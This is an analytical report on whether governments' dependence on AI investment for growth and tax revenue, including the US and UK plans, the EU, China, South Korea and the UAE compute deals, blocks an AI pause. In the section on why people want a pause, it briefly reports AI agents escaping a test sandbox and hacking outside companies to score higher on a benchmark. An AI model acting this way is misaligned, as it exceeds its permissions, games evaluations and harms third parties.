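# AI Investment as a Government Growth and Fiscal Strategy, and Its Effect on the Politics of an AI Pause

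## The claim that governments cannot afford an AI pause

In May 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). Since 2024 many governments have included AI, and the data centres that run it, in their plans for growth and tax revenue. Sacks summed up an argument that has developed around those plans: a country whose economy depends on AI investment can no longer afford to slow the technology down, even if its leaders come to think it dangerous.

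Sacks was not in charge of AI policy when he wrote this. Bose reported for Reuters on 26 March that he had reached the end of his time as a "special government employee", a status that US rules limit to 130 days of work in twelve months. He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which only makes recommendations. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) names him as co-chair, and the members include Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Sacks was also a partner at Craft Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded. His sentence is therefore good evidence of how a well-placed adviser and investor argued the case, but much weaker evidence about the economy or about why those in office acted as they did.

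### What a slowdown would stop and leave running

AI companies use their computers for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, while a cluster of a few chips can run a copy. Serving millions of customers takes many copies, but a government could still forbid training and permit inference, and much of the economic argument depends on whether it would.

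A pause is a government-enforced halt to training models above some level of capability or computing power, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. An open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months on training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A later letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That letter had over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Barnett's design would prohibit training above a threshold of computing power, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. People could keep using existing models.

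Pacing is milder than a pause because it slows the improvement of frontier models without stopping development. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed it in September 2026 and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

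A data-centre moratorium temporarily bans building or approving new data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop companies from constructing or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains, electricity bills and the environment. It would also bar exports of computing hardware for AI use to countries without comparable laws. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described these measures as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but the bill would not forbid AI development. Companies could keep training any models they liked on chips they had already installed, although a shortage of new chips would eventually slow them down.

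People who ask for a pause or for pacing mostly fear losing control of AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei cites that incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, which more than 1,200 people signed (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They sought the government's help because, according to the statement, competition discourages any one company or country from slowing alone (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).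 Supporters of data-centre moratoriums often have other worries. New York, for example, halted large projects in July to write rules protecting its environment and power grid (Associated Press, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026).

### What "halting the economy" would mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is the percentage rise in that value after inflation. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI means chips, buildings and power equipment. It counts towards GDP as investment in the year the company spends the money, whether or not the data centre ever earns it back.

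A small part of GDP can account for a large part of its growth. If an economy grows from 100 to 102 while spending on data centres rises from 1 to 2, data centres make up about 2% of output but half of the growth. This is how Goldman Sachs' estimate that US AI investment is roughly 2% of GDP, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, can be consistent with Sacks' figure that AI made up 75% of growth in the first quarter of 2026. It also means that AI spending has to keep rising to keep adding to growth, even if it is already high.

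Taken literally, Sacks's sentence is too strong even on his own figure. The economy grew 2% in that quarter, and it would still have grown by about half a percent if AI spending had stayed level. Even with no growth, it would have produced as much as the year before. Growth of half a percent would still make for a poor year, and a fall in AI spending would have made it worse, as would any damage to share prices or jobs.

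The three kinds of slowdown would also affect this spending differently. A moratorium cuts construction directly. A pause on training leaves construction legal and lets companies keep earning money from existing models, but it removes one of the main reasons to build. Barnett points out that the current wave of data-centre investment assumes models will keep improving, so some of it would presumably stop if they didn't. How much would stop depends on the share of new capacity that companies want for inference on models they already have. The moratorium would therefore affect the growth figures soonest, although it restricts training the least.

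### Five links in the argument

Between a government's enthusiasm for AI and its refusal to pause lie several steps, and each could fail:

1. Governments adopt AI as a plan for growth.
2. Their economies and budgets come to rely on it.
3. A pause would cut the income they rely on.
4. Officials expect that loss.
5. The expectation changes what they decide.

It is easiest to check whether governments have adopted AI as a growth plan, because they publish strategies and budgets and sign investment deals in public. Funded targets would be evidence that they have, while a strategy that lists AI among many priorities without funding it would be evidence against. Bove credits Sacks with leading the US administration's AI Action Plan, which called for fast development and a rapid build-out of infrastructure. However, such documents describe what governments hope for, and a minister can promise that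 AI will transform an economy even if it has had very little effect there so far.

Evidence that a government relies on AI investment has to come from national accounts, tax receipts and debt forecasts. The evidence would be stronger if AI investment still contributed a lot to growth after subtracting imported chips, which are another country's output, or if the public debt forecast were poor without a productivity gain from AI. It would be weaker if the builders, electricity and capital now going into data centres would otherwise have gone into something of similar value, but this is hard to establish because national accounts record only what happened. The form of reliance may also differ by country. One may depend on current construction, another on share prices that keep households spending, and a third on productivity gains that have not yet arrived.

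The effect of a pause on income is even harder to estimate, because no government has halted frontier training. The closest precedent is OpenAI's halt to its own training after the July breach, but one company's decision is weak evidence about an order that covers every company. Economists can build models, look at how markets react to bad news about AI, or study halts in other industries, but their answers will depend heavily on the design of the pause. Barnett wants inference to continue partly because a pause would then do less material and political damage. But he also says that, as a last resort, states that do not trust the monitoring used to distinguish training from inference may have to switch off the chips altogether, which would also end the income from existing models.

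The cost of a pause also rises over time. Barnett collects estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A limit meant to last more than a few months would therefore need restrictions on research, and probably a threshold that falls over time.

Forecasts of the output lost to a pause usually assume that AI development would otherwise go smoothly. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is even partly right, some of the income that a pause seems to cost would be lost even without one.

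Officials' speeches are not very good evidence of what they expect, because speeches are meant to persuade. An official who wants fast AI development for military reasons, for example, may find it easier to talk about growth. Internal forecasts and private memos would be better evidence, as would admissions that go against the speaker's interests. Officials also don't all expect the same thing. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, state legislators who had led the passage of frontier AI safety laws called on the companies to pace development together. *Behind the Curtain* describes Republicans in swing states backing away from data centres because voters dislike them.

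The effect on decisions is the hardest link to establish. The United States has not paused AI development, but this proves very little. In late September 2026, after Amodei's first essay, President Trump gathered AI executives at the White House on terms that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A government afraid for its growth rate would behave like that, but so would one that thought the danger was exaggerated. The evidence would be much stronger if a leader accepted the danger, had a rival's verified promise to stop as well, and still refused to pause because of the economic loss. Without such a case, researchers can compare governments with more and less at stake, or look for governments that knowingly gave up AI investment.

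New York is a partial case of the latter. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that the governor halted new projects needing more than 50 megawatts while large electricity users, including data centres, were seeking grid connections for over 12 gigawatts. She was turning away a lot of money, at least for a while. But the order restricts construction, not AI training, and a state governor is not responsible for national growth.

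The later links can hold even where an earlier one fails. If a well-designed pause would cost little, officials could still reject it because they mistakenly fear the cost. In that case, better economic analysis might change the policy. Leaders of an economy that depends heavily on AI might pause anyway, because something frightened them more than a recession. How much an economy depends on AI, how much its officials believe it does, and whether that belief settled a decision are therefore separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

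### Impossible or expensive

The argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, dependence on AI investment makes a pause impossible because no government would accept the loss, whatever it learned about the danger. In the weak version, a leader weighs the harm expected from continuing against the votes, allies and revenue that a pause would lose, and dependence makes those losses larger.

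A single example of a government halting something its economy relied on would refute the strong version as a general rule. It would not refute the weak version, which doesn't specify how large the economic cost of a pause would be and so tells us little until someone estimates it. A cost that would deter a leader who is mildly worried about AI might not deter one who has just seen a disaster.

Barnett's position is closer to the weak version. He lists society's growing dependence on AI as a political obstacle to restraint and rates it as difficult to reverse. He rates other developments, such as continued algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models, as "almost impossible" to reverse. He also thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh the immediate downsides of stopping, though he expects people to see those downsides more easily than the risks.

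Governments might also refuse a pause because of rivalry with China, lobbying by AI companies, or disbelief in the danger. Rivalry is prominent in the debate among people who take the danger seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) answered that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to reach a deal with China. He argued that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow.

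These explanations lead to different predictions. If a government refuses to pause because it fears China, a verifiable agreement with Beijing should make it willing to pause, whereas a government that depends on AI investment would still refuse. If a government doubts that AI is dangerous, a serious accident should make it more willing to pause. The effect of lobbying is harder to distinguish from that of dependence, because a company that wants to avoid a pause has every reason to tell officials how much growth and tax revenue they would lose.

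## What national AI strategies promise for growth

In a national AI strategy, a government sets out what it expects from AI and how it plans to get it. The United States and Britain both published one in 2025. Both governments want companies to build data centres quickly, but only Britain's gave a figure for the growth it expected to follow.

### The American plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House published in July 2025, described AI as a race for global dominance that the country must win. It promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", along with well-paid construction jobs and a higher standard of living for all Americans. It set no target for GDP, productivity or tax revenue, but it asked federal agencies to find out how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks and how it affects jobs and wages. In the introduction,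 Sacks, Marco Rubio (as national security adviser) and the science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that they expected the winner to gain both economic and military benefits, so we can't tell from the plan alone how much of the policy rests on growth.

The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The infrastructure pillar is the most relevant to near-term growth because it concerns construction. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, the administration wanted to exempt many data-centre projects from full environmental review, extend a federal fast-track programme for large infrastructure to cover them, explore a single nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act, and open federal land to builders. To supply the electricity, it proposed to stop power plants from closing early, get more out of existing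 transmission lines, and connect new sources that can run on demand.

The administration also saw state governments as an obstacle. It told agencies with AI-related funding to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and to give less where those rules might make the funding less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but did not define "prudent".

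The plan is not binding, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan key insights* points out, but Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, covering data-centre permits, exports of American AI systems, and federal purchases of models the administration considers biased. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) found that the permit order repeated many of the plan's recommendations on permits. According to TechTarget, the administration also told the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits for data-centre projects costing at least $500 million. The orders are better evidence than the plan that the government had adopted AI construction as a policy, because agencies have to carry them out.

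In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI and federal data for research. The Department of Energy expects it to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

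The plan has no provision for slowing AI down, but the administration accepted that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that this makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. It asked for research on controlling AI systems, plans to respond when they fail, and government tests of whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also wanted to explore features that reveal where advanced chips are, to keep them out of hostile countries, and to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects. A pause would need much the same tools, since Barnett's design depends on knowing where large clusters of chips are and what they are used for.

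One passage weakens the case that a pause would deprive the economy of most of AI's benefits. The administration writes that the bottleneck "is not necessarily the availability of models, tools, or applications" but slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations such as those in healthcare. If that is right, companies could gain a lot by making better use of existing models, which they could still do during a pause on training. The models of December 2026 are also much stronger than those of July 2025, so organisations that were slow to adopt the older ones presumably have more catching up to do. This reasoning doesn't apply to the construction jobs, because companies build partly in the hope of better models.

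### The British plan

The British strategy began as an independent report, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford. It made 50 recommendations, and in January 2025 Keir Starmer's government said it would take all of them forward. *AI Opportunities Action Plan a summary*, from BCS, the professional body for computing, notes that the government agreed only in part on some points.

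The UK government's main tool for getting data centres built is the AI Growth Zone, an area where it speeds up planning permission and helps data centres connect to the electricity grid. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan government response* presents the zones as a way to attract private investment. The government also promised a twentyfold increase by 2030 in the capacity of the AI Research Resource, a set of public computers that researchers and start-ups can use for free. Starmer later described this as a twentyfold expansion of "UK compute capacity", which would be a far bigger undertaking if it included commercial data centres.

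The latest official progress report, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), came out in January 2026. By then the government had met 38 of its 50 commitments. It had designated five Growth Zones, which it credited with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. It had also switched on a new supercomputer in Bristol and set aside up to £500 million to back British AI companies. Most of the achievements in Starmer's foreword are money committed, schemes launched and training courses delivered. They show that the government is carrying out the plan, but they don't measure its effect on growth.

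Some of the jobs are also years away. In a letter about the South Wales zone, the UK government (2025) expected about £10 billion of private investment and over 5,000 jobs "over the next decade". That is roughly £2 million of investment per job, about the same as for all five zones together. Data centres are expensive because of the chips inside them, and they employ few people once built.

In the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs that 70% to 75% of the value of data centres goes to chips, and so largely to Taiwan and Korea. If that share applied to the £28.2 billion, about £20 billion or more would pay for imports, leaving £7 billion to £8.5 billion for British builders, suppliers and landowners. Narayan also said that almost none of the money for the zones was public.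 The government therefore risks little of its own money, but it can't order private companies to keep building if they lose interest.

Narayan described the British approach as mostly about adoption. The government is "not trying to spend a huge amount of public money" on a frontier language model, and supports invention only in selected areas such as drug discovery, computer vision and chips for inference. So a pause on training frontier language models would leave most of the government's own work unaffected. It would mainly threaten the Growth Zones, and only to the extent that their investors are counting on stronger models.

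Ministers have nevertheless spoken as if growth depended entirely on AI. The government wrote in the South Wales letter that "there is no path to growth without tech and AI front and centre". Even before Labour took office, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, was telling accountants that wider use of digital technology could create much more room in the budget, according to ICAEW's *UK could net £59bn through better tech use*.

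### Where the £47 billion comes from

The UK government's press release launching its AI strategy, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI, "if fully embraced", could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. According to the release, the gains, "if fully realised", could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade.

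The IMF's estimate comes from a two-page box in *Slowdown in Global Medium-Term Growth* (2024), a chapter of its global forecast. Its staff modelled a British economy in which AI takes over some tasks and helps workers with others. In the first scenario, AI mostly helps people whose jobs it complements, such as professionals and managers, and output ends up almost 10% higher. In the second, the staff also assumed that AI raises productivity across the economy, and output ends up 16% higher. Most of the gain comes in the first ten years.

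Output growth of 16% over ten years is about 1.5% a year, and growth of just under 10% is about 0.9% a year. These are the top and bottom of the IMF's range for Britain. The government quoted the top figure, which rests on an assumption the staff put into the model, that AI would raise productivity across the economy.

The press release doesn't show how it converted the gains into pounds, but the arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Britain's GDP was about £2.9 trillion in 2024. Sixteen per cent of that is about £460 billion, and a tenth of £460 billion is £46 billion. So the £47 billion seems to be the average amount AI would add to annual output each year for a decade, on top of the gains from earlier years. On this reading, annual output would be more than £460 billion higher by the end of the decade. Many readers will have taken the figure to mean a steady £47 billion a year, which would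 make the economy less than 2% larger than it would otherwise be.

"Productivity" is also ambiguous. It can mean output per worker, which rises when workers get more equipment, or total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output that extra labour and equipment cannot explain. In the IMF's second version, output rises by 16% but TFP by almost 4%. Much of the difference comes from companies investing in more capital. People would not have 16% more to spend, because they would have to fund that capital by consuming less for a while or by sending some of the profits to foreign investors.

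The gains would also be uneven. IMF staff found that incomes would rise by 2% for low-income workers and almost 14% for high-income workers. The press release's promise of "more money in the pockets of working people" is consistent with the model but omits that high-income workers would gain the most.

In the IMF's 2024 review of the British economy, staff put long-term potential growth at 1.3% a year. That forecast did not assume the 1.5-point boost from AI, which would have more than doubled it. Staff said a bigger-than-expected payoff from AI might raise growth, but that AI's effect on productivity was highly uncertain.

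The government's wording was more cautious when it announced that it would write a plan than when it launched the plan. In the earlier announcement, preserved in the OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, it warned that the effect would depend on how widely people developed and adopted AI, and that the gains could be gradual. The launch press release qualified the claim only with "if" and "up to". Livermore (2025), a Treasury minister, repeated the 1.5-point figure that July in *Business*, a written answer to Parliament, but made it conditional on the country embracing AI "fully and safely".

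### How other forecasts compare

By 2026 the IMF had gathered a much wider set of estimates. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI raises the level of total factor productivity in advanced economies by between less than 1% and 35% over a decade. For Britain it cites an estimate of 0.1% to 0.5% a year, above the European average and level with the United States.

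Much of the gap between this range and the far higher 1.5% is a matter of definition, since the 1.5% is growth in output and the new range is for TFP alone. The older model's optimistic version has TFP rising by almost 4% over a decade, or a little under 0.4% a year, which falls inside the new range. The lower end has changed more. At 0.1% a year, voters and finance ministers would hardly notice AI's effect on growth.

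The estimates vary so much because both the share of tasks that AI can help with and the gain on each task are uncertain. Bellon and colleagues report studies that put the share between 23% and 80% and the gain between 15% and 55%. Multiplying the two low figures gives an overall gain of about 3.5%, and multiplying the two high ones gives 44%. This is only a rough guide, because not all companies will adopt AI and wages are only part of their costs, but it shows that defensible inputs can produce very different estimates. The task studies behind the 15% to 55% range date from 2023 and tested much weaker models than companies use now. Bellon and colleagues acknowledge that current estimates may be too low if AI also speeds up research and invention.

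The British government has meanwhile switched to an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2025), another written government answer to Parliament, equated this in November 2025 with £55 billion to £140 billion of extra output in 2030. Ministers repeated those numbers in June 2026 in the *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans*. The Boston Consulting Group was more cautious about productivity. In *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity*, it expected gains of 0.3 to 0.8 points a year, worth £400 billion to £1 trillion in total over a decade.

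The top productivity figure fell from 1.5 to 1.3 and then 0.8, while the top figure in pounds rose from £47 billion to £140 billion and then £1 trillion. The £47 billion is the average yearly increase, the £140 billion is the extra output in a single later year, and the £1 trillion is the sum over all ten years. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to the growth of a £3 trillion economy, a politician could truthfully announce a gain of £15 billion in the first year, about £150 billion a year by the tenth, or more than £800 billion over the decade.

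These forecasts compare an economy that adopts AI with one that doesn't, so they don't show how much growth a pause would prevent. Under a pause on training, companies could still adopt existing models. The IMF published its 1.5% forecast in April 2024, before any of today's models existed, so it is hard to argue that the gain depends on models nobody has built yet. Estimating the growth lost to a pause would require separating the value of better models from the value of wider use.

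Bellon and colleagues come closest to doing this for Britain. In their model, halving the regulatory constraints on AI and training more people in AI skills would together raise the output gains by two thirds, while even moderate disruptions to foreign models could cause large losses of output. This suggests that, for a country that mostly uses foreign AI, a pause that cut off access to existing models would be much more harmful than one that delayed the next generation.

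### What changed in Britain during 2026

At London Tech Week in June 2026, Starmer was still praising AI's effect across the country, while urging technology companies to do more to keep people safe (Moore, 2026, *Keir Starmer says the UK is "on the precipice of something"*). Andy Burnham succeeded him later in the year. According to a newspaper report that the chair of the Business and Trade Committee read out in July, Burnham's team was worried about a model of growth centred on the United States and "unfettered tech boosterism".

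Burnham's government kept the growth strategy but placed more emphasis on British companies and on security. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out a package to bring the benefits of AI to "every postcode", help home-grown AI firms expand, and protect the country from threats. Five weeks later Burnham warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, as PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) reported. He called on other nations to agree urgently that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

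This is some evidence that a government which has promised growth from AI will still talk about its dangers. It is weaker evidence that such a government would support a pause, because agreeing on a principle doesn't reduce investment, and a government can endorse human control while disagreeing with its critics about what control requires.

### The European Union, China and South Korea

The European Union's strategy focuses more on training AI models than Britain's does. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, which aims to bring together €200 billion of investment, most of it private, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" to train very large models. Two months later the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan proposed up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and set a goal of at least tripling the EU's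 data-centre capacity within five to seven years. A pause on frontier training would remove much of the gigafactories' stated purpose, although their owners could use them for inference instead.

The EU also has the most detailed AI law of any large economy, the AI Act, and the Commission has cited competitiveness as a reason to soften it. In November 2025 it proposed to delay the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job or loan applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the new date would be August 2028. The Commission argued that companies could not comply on time because the technical standards were late, and that simpler rules would save them money and help Europe compete. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the later dates in May 2026.

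The delay shows that worries about growth can change AI rules even after a parliament has passed them. The Commission gave way on rules that would have burdened thousands of ordinary businesses using AI, but it kept the main duties of companies that make general-purpose models, including the duty to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful ones. The rules for frontier developers are the closest to what a pause would require, and they affect only a few companies, most of them American. Europe would therefore probably lose less economically from restricting these companies than the United States would.

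China's "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is mostly about adoption. Its targets are for new AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for the "intelligent economy" to be an important source of growth by 2030. The five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 continues the policy. AI Plus also includes instructions to guard against opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic discrimination, but nothing about slowing development. A government that wants AI to be widely used could accept a pause on training more easily than a ban on use, but it would also want assurance that the pause wasn't a way of keeping China behind.

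A global pause that restricted hardware would need South Korea's help, because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that advanced AI chips need. President Lee Jae-myung wants to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers and raise its potential growth rate to 3%. His government has set up a fund of 150 trillion won (roughly $100 billion) for AI, chips and other advanced industries. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A pause would rely on the same kind of threshold, but the Act requires developers who cross it to manage risks rather than stop. South Korea could keep its domestic AI strategy through a pause and still lose export income if other countries stopped building data centres.

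| Country | Growth claim | Main instrument | Wording on safety or slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Industrial revolution"; no GDP figure | Faster permits, more power, pressure on state rules | Test frontier models for security risks; no provision for slowing |
| United Kingdom | Up to £47 billion a year; later £55–140 billion in 2030 | AI Growth Zones and public computing power | Safe AI is "a precondition for growth"; in 2026, humans must keep control |
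| European Union | €200 billion of investment | Gigafactories and simpler rules | Duties for the makers of powerful models; delays for high-risk uses |
| China | AI in over 90% of its potential uses by 2030 | State-led adoption across industries | Guard against opaque or unreliable models |
| South Korea | Potential growth of 3% | Public fund for AI and chips | Safety duties above a threshold of computing power |

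### Promising growth and giving it up

All five governments have adopted AI as a growth strategy and backed it with laws, orders or money. Their strategy documents are less useful for judging how much growth they expect, because governments write them partly for investors, who like large numbers and fast permits. The British press release of January 2025 ends with praise from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and many other companies that stood to gain from the plan. Ministers had little reason to use the bottom of the IMF's range in that setting.

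Amodei was among those who praised the plan, calling it "a bold approach" that could help unlock AI's potential. Twenty months later, he asked for frontier development to slow down. A person or government can support both a plan like this and a slowdown, because much of what these strategies promise comes from using AI more widely.

In its progress report, the British government described safe and trusted AI as "a precondition for growth and public service transformation". If ministers meant this literally, evidence that frontier models were unsafe would be a reason to slow down for the sake of growth. Under that heading, the government listed £240 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, along with new standards and money for regulators. These measures can reveal a danger, but they don't specify what the government would do about it.

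The people who write national AI strategies rarely have to decide how much growth they would give up to make an AI disaster less likely. Starmer could promise £47 billion a year without deciding this because nobody was asking him to choose when he launched his plan.

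## Gulf compute deals and other cross-border investment pledges

Compute deals combine access to AI chips with investment in data centres. A government has less freedom to abandon such a deal than to drop its own AI strategy, which it can do alone, because a foreign government and several large companies are also parties to the deal. Whether a deal would hinder a pause depends on its terms, especially on who would lose money and whether they could obtain compensation.

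The most ambitious example is the agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), signed in May 2025 when Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The UAE gets advanced American chips. In return, it invests in American data centres and prevents China from getting the chips.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE and U.S. governments announced a ten-square-mile campus with room for 5 gigawatts of data centres. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the campus in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) as the largest outside the United States. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster of chips for OpenAI.

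The Emirati AI company G42 is building the site. G42 is closely tied to the state, since it is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 is also paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, as the partners announced in SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), and Nvidia will supply its GB300 systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, judges in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that G42 probably owns the chips as well. If so, the Emirati side bears most of the construction risk.

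Since 2023 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to the Gulf for fear that they would end up in China, and the 2025 agreement with the UAE left the Commerce Department to release them in stages. The department issued the first licences in October 2025, but none to G42 (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*). In November it allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on strict security and reporting conditions (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Under the reported terms that Epoch AI cites, G42 or Oracle could eventually buy 100,000 chips a year, about three times as many.

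In July 2026 the department went much further with a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which lets UAE government agencies, eight American companies (including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft), G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. Everyone else there still needs one. Much of the press wrongly described the rule as lifting the requirement for the whole country, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise. The department wants both to become American companies by then, and if they haven't, they must apply again to keep their status.

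By December 2026, G42's data-centre company Khazna had finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts and had started commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. This roughly meets the original schedule, but 200 megawatts is only 4% of the planned campus. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt around January 2028. Its latest satellite image of the site is from November 2025, so the forecast depends heavily on construction speeds at other sites.

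### The Iran war

Much of that construction took place during a war. After the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location.

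Reuters' sources expected the first phase to go ahead with extra protection. The UAE was likely to replace the rest of the single campus with data centres spread around the country, some underground and perhaps a few inside mountains. But G42 said work was progressing as planned.

The UAE therefore responded to a direct military threat by making the project more expensive, which suggests that it strongly wants the computing power. The war also gave the Commerce Department a new reason to allow the chip exports. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, cited both the UAE's support for the American campaign against Iran and its renewed promise to invest. The US might still want to reward an ally even if it no longer needed the money, so the growth argument can't explain the whole deal.

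### Pledged, signed and spent

In March 2025 the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, a pledge much larger than the campus. Reuters reported at the time that the administration had not explained how the investments would reach that sum (*White House*, 2025, republished in the Nigerian newspaper THISDAY). Some of the deals were old, and the only fully new one seemed to be an aluminium smelter.

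Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual output. The country could not pay that out of its income for long. Its sovereign wealth funds hold well over $1.5 trillion, so it could meet much of the pledge by moving existing savings into American assets. But unlike building a data centre, buying shares in an American company from another investor adds nothing to American output.

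In May 2025 Trump added more than $200 billion of commercial deals. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) gives dollar values for only a few of them: $14.5 billion for Boeing aircraft, $4 billion for the smelter and $60 billion for oil and gas production. None of these has much to do with AI, and an AI pause would not affect them.

The AI part of the pledge is a promise to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", so its cost depends on how much the UAE builds at home. Epoch AI estimates that the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will cost $37.9 billion including chips, while Reuters reported $30 billion. At Epoch AI's estimate, matching all 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion, or 14% of the $1.4 trillion. Matching only the 200 megawatts that G42 has built would cost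 less than $8 billion. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) describes a narrower test, in which the UAE matches the value of the chips it receives dollar for dollar.

Official figures don't show how much of this money has arrived. In May 2025 the White House put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. In its July 2026 export rule, the Commerce Department put it at "over $1 trillion". Direct investment normally means owning at least a tenth of a business, and such holdings are very unlikely to have grown almost thirtyfold in three years. The larger figure presumably also includes ordinary shares and bonds, and perhaps promises, so it isn't evidence that the UAE has begun to pay the $1.4 trillion.

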